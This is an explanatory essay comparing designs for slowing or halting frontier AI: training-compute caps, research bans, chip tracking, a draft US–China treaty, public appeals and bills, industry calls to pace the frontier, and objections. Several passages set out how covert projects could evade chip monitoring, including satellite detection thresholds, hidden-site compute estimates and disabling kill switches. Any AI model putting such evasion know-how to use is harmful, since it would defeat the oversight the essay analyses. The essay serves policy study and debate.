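Supporters of the draft treaty answer that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than any inspection system would. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, but that is a poor argument for adding more. A better reply is that limits on research could spare authorities from monitoring ever smaller computers as AI methods improved. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, a single H100 could do the work that takes 16 today after about two and a half years.

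This reply holds only if the research limits work, and only for methods of checking whose benefits justify the intrusion. Whistleblower channels pose little threat to privacy. Software that reads the work of thousands of researchers, or the conversations of everyone who uses an AI model, would need much stronger legal limits than the draft treaty contains.

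## Which design would suit a slowdown in frontier AI?

Some advocates of slowing frontier AI want a few months to finish safety tests, while others want progress to slow for several years or stop for decades. A cap on training compute best suits a pause of months, because it affects only a few very large training runs and could start almost at once. A slowdown of several years also requires governments to know where the chips are. A halt of decades probably also requires limits on research and a coalition that includes the United States and China.

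In this table, the judgments about months, years and a long halt assume that both countries take part.

| Design | Pause of months | Slowdown of a few years | Long halt | One country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction freeze | Little effect, since existing chips keep running | Useful if chip production stops too | Weakens as methods improve | Developers build or rent abroad |
| Training compute cap | Best fit | Works while inspectors can find the chips | Weakens as methods improve | Lasts about as long as the country's lead |
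| Research ban | Too slow to define and check | Developers still scale up old methods | Weakens as hardware grows | Rivals continue and researchers can move |
| Combination | More than a short pause needs | Strong but intrusive | The only plausible choice | Gives up the lead without stopping rivals |

### Two public appeals

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to impose the pause if companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk.

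The letter set a clear minimum length for the pause but was vague about which models it covered. OpenAI had not said how much compute GPT-4 took, and nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. The letter also didn't name anyone to check compliance. No leading developer announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company in July 2023, and within about a year Google and Anthropic had released models that beat GPT-4 on many tests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as compliance. OpenAI had probably planned that delay anyway, so the wait for its next large model is poor evidence that the letter worked.

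President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a measurable trigger. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government but could go ahead with them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The institute tried a different design in October 2025, with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Tens of thousands of people signed. The statement has no time limit and no measurable trigger, so a developer could agree with it and keep training, on the grounds that its next model would not be superintelligent. It also doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists agree, whereas California's nuclear moratorium has the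 state energy commission decide whether its condition has been met.

A version of the idea reached Congress within a year. In September 2026 Senator Sanders, who had already proposed the federal freeze on data centers, and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

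The bill names an enforcer and sets penalties, so it is a much more complete design than either appeal. But it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. The pause would last until an agency that doesn't yet exist had written its rules, and even existing agencies took more than three years to replace the pause on virus research. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to become law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

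### The fullest combined design

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that combines limits on training, chips and research. People could keep building data centers and running existing models, but inspectors would have to know where the chips were and what they were being used for.

The training limits depend on the total compute used:

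| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The main ban would have affected models that were ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and methods will improve. The separate limit on further training deals with models whose files are already public. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but they could prevent anyone from greatly improving them. An international technical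 body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight plans for international AI agreements, reports that other proposals set the cap as high as 10²⁷ FLOP. That cap would permit runs a thousand times larger than the draft allows.

The draft would require any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. That size fits the training limits. At the fairly optimistic speed the draft assumes, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal private cluster could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

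Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, with monitoring added, while owners of small clusters would move them into larger facilities and use them remotely. Officials would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and take two years to find the rest. But the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to collect every covered cluster, so most members following the draft's timetable would be in breach by the fifth month.

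Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each one to a declared facility. The United States and China, as the first members of the executive council, could also limit annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a data center was training a forbidden model, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

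Research limits would apply alongside the limits on chips and training. An international office would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. This power is a sensible response to the slowness of earlier research rules, but it would make researchers less certain about what was legal.

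**Enforcement.** Members would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force, even in a country that had never joined. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

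The draft describes a gradual start in which the United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year and warn each other of very large training runs. They would adopt the full agreement only after testing ways to check compliance. Countries have built up to arms control treaties in a similar way, but developers could keep training larger models throughout the preparation. The draft warns that waiting would make chips harder to track and might produce models too dangerous even to run.

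The agreement would have unlimited duration, and its articles set no conditions for lifting the halt, though the accompanying explanation suggests some. One is that researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, should have been solving alignment problems for years. Others are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build more advanced AI. Any amendment would need the consent of every council member, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to lift. Earlier moratoria suggest that such a halt would last a long time, which is what its drafters want.

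### Would either half work alone?

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute alone or research alone would fail, because AI could keep improving through whichever was left unrestricted. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, which by the same estimate cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary improvement.

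If compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a six-month cap on training compute alone would allow about 2.4 months of normal progress, and a six-month ban on research alone about 3.6 months. Either measure would therefore stop roughly half of normal progress, and that share would be the same for a two-year freeze or a pause of any other length.

Even so, a cap alone makes more sense for six months than for six years. If the aim is only to finish some tests, a few months of improvement in methods is tolerable. Research limits would also take time to set up, since officials would have to classify the work and find the people doing it, and the pause might end before they agreed on the categories. *The Closing Window* similarly says that some research limits would probably be needed to restrain AI "for more than a few months".

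The level of the cap matters too. Suppose the best existing models took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and governments set the cap at 10²⁴. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a legal training run could match those models after a little over four years. With tenfold annual improvement, it would take two years. A low cap therefore gives governments some time to work out research limits, but methods would keep improving and developers could use all the improvements when the cap ended.

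Over several years, hidden chips are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could monitor declared chips and track new ones even if dangerous training came to need much less compute. They expect the search for already hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts (around 10,000 H100 equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. At the speed the draft agreement assumes, a site just below that size could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, 10²⁶ in about four months, and 10²⁷ in just over three years.

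Satellites alone could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁷ but would be almost useless for one of 10²⁴. Enforcing the lower cap would depend on sales records, inspections and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only 0.05 percent of the world's total.

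A hidden site would become a bigger problem each year as training methods improved. If they improved threefold a year, then after a little over four years the site could train a model in about a day that now takes it four months. Limits on research would slow this improvement during a long halt, but they would still be hard to enforce.

A construction freeze would add little to a cap during a short pause. Over several years, it would reduce the number of new chips that inspectors had to track, if it applied in every country that could host the chips. The draft gets the same benefit by limiting chip production, which is much more concentrated than construction.

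### Acting alone or with China

A country can stop alone without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years if other countries ignored it.

Gan's model, which gives a halted leader up to 12 months, also shows how a slowdown in one country could backfire. If the leader adopts a rule that limits its monthly risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the world's total risk rises. This happens because the rule slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, so the follower catches up at a dangerous stage. If the model is right, a country that can pause only once, and briefly, should choose its timing carefully.

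AI companies now accept much of this reasoning. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They didn't ask for a pause. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

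Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. David Sacks, a former Trump official, thinks slowing down would simply help adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid to write rules in their own favor.

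Critics of the industry also distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the companies police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. This objection is fair, because a slowdown can protect the leading company, but it is a much weaker argument against a government setting the pace than against Anthropic doing so.

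In November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessment, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Unlike a compute cap, a speed limit requires someone to measure how fast AI is improving. METR's estimate of that rate for Anthropic was too uncertain to support a legal limit. Such a limit would need a narrower measurement or a simpler substitute such as compute.

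Governments are further from agreement than the companies. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, Cappelletti reports. China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. For now, the designs that could support a long halt lack the members they need.

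### Plan A's different bargain

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, but it takes nearly the opposite approach to research, requiring companies to publish their algorithms. In Gan's summary of the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it in 2040.

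Publication makes a secret lead less valuable because everyone starts from the same knowledge. It also gives that knowledge to anyone running a hidden project, which is why the draft agreement restricts publication. Plan A therefore depends more on controlling hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. A covert project using smuggled chips could then not keep pace with the open projects, he says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

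Because hardware would accumulate, he suggests making new data centers easy to destroy if the agreement broke down. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's chips, or build its data centers in a third country, for example the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. This might prevent a sudden race, but only if neither government found a way to disable the switches first.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, uses the plan as a standard for judging data center bans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he tells readers to ask whether a politician proposing such a ban has "a vision for where all of this ends up". This is a good question for the federal data center bill, whose conditions for resuming construction are mostly about jobs, electricity and the environment. It is a weaker objection to a ban in a town that only wants less noise.

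### The case against any moratorium

The most direct objection is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. Amodei wants to slow down, but he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The draft agreement would keep existing models available, along with specialized tools such as those for medical diagnosis, which reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

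Whether a halt is worth the benefits it delays depends on the size of those benefits, the length of the delay and the danger avoided. Suppose, with invented figures, that more advanced AI would save ten million lives a year and that a halt delays it by ten years. The halt would then lose 100 million lives that AI would have saved. With eight billion people alive, it would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Scher and colleagues, who point to many experts with estimates of around 10 percent, would think a halt could easily do that. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would conclude that it couldn't, since a halt can't remove more risk than there is. A six-month pause would lose a twentieth as many lives, so people who disagree about a long halt may still agree on a short one.

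A second worry is concentrated power. Under the draft, the executive council could change the treaty for every member, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and might face attack if they tried to develop superintelligence. The United States and China could veto each other's proposals, but countries like India and Brazil couldn't block anything the two agreed on. The council could admit more members, which would be fairer, but each new veto would make it harder to approve an inspection or ease a limit.

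Cheaters might also gain most from a halt, because the countries that complied would no longer be competing with them. The draft relies on inspections and the threat of force to prevent cheating. That threat might deter a small country but is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI compute. If either government broke the halt, the other would probably have to choose between a dangerous confrontation and restarting its own program.

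Critics who accept that AI is dangerous often prefer rules that let development continue. A government could license developers, require outside tests before release, or hold companies liable for harm. It could also help defenders prepare, for example by giving them early access to models that find security flaws. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would always keep up, since some attacks, perhaps including those with engineered diseases, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

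Review before release lets the reviewer test a finished model instead of guessing what a training run will produce, and it would delay only the models that failed. Its main weakness, which the federal data center bill shares, is that a developer can use a model privately before anyone reviews it. Outside evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, would partly fix this if they had the power to stop the work.

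The AI Futures Project has quantified the effect of a stricter kind of review, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. Gan reports that in the group's worked example, this review lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. These figures are the group's judgments about a scenario, not measurements. They suggest that people who expect strict review to help a great deal could still find the remaining danger unacceptable.

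Governments could prepare for either policy before settling that disagreement. *The Closing Window* argues that governments that want strong assurance that developers comply need largely the same system for monitoring chips whether they aim to slow AI, steer it toward safer methods or halt it. A government that registered large clusters and placed trained inspectors in the leading companies to carry out reviews would already have much of what it needed for a six-month cap.
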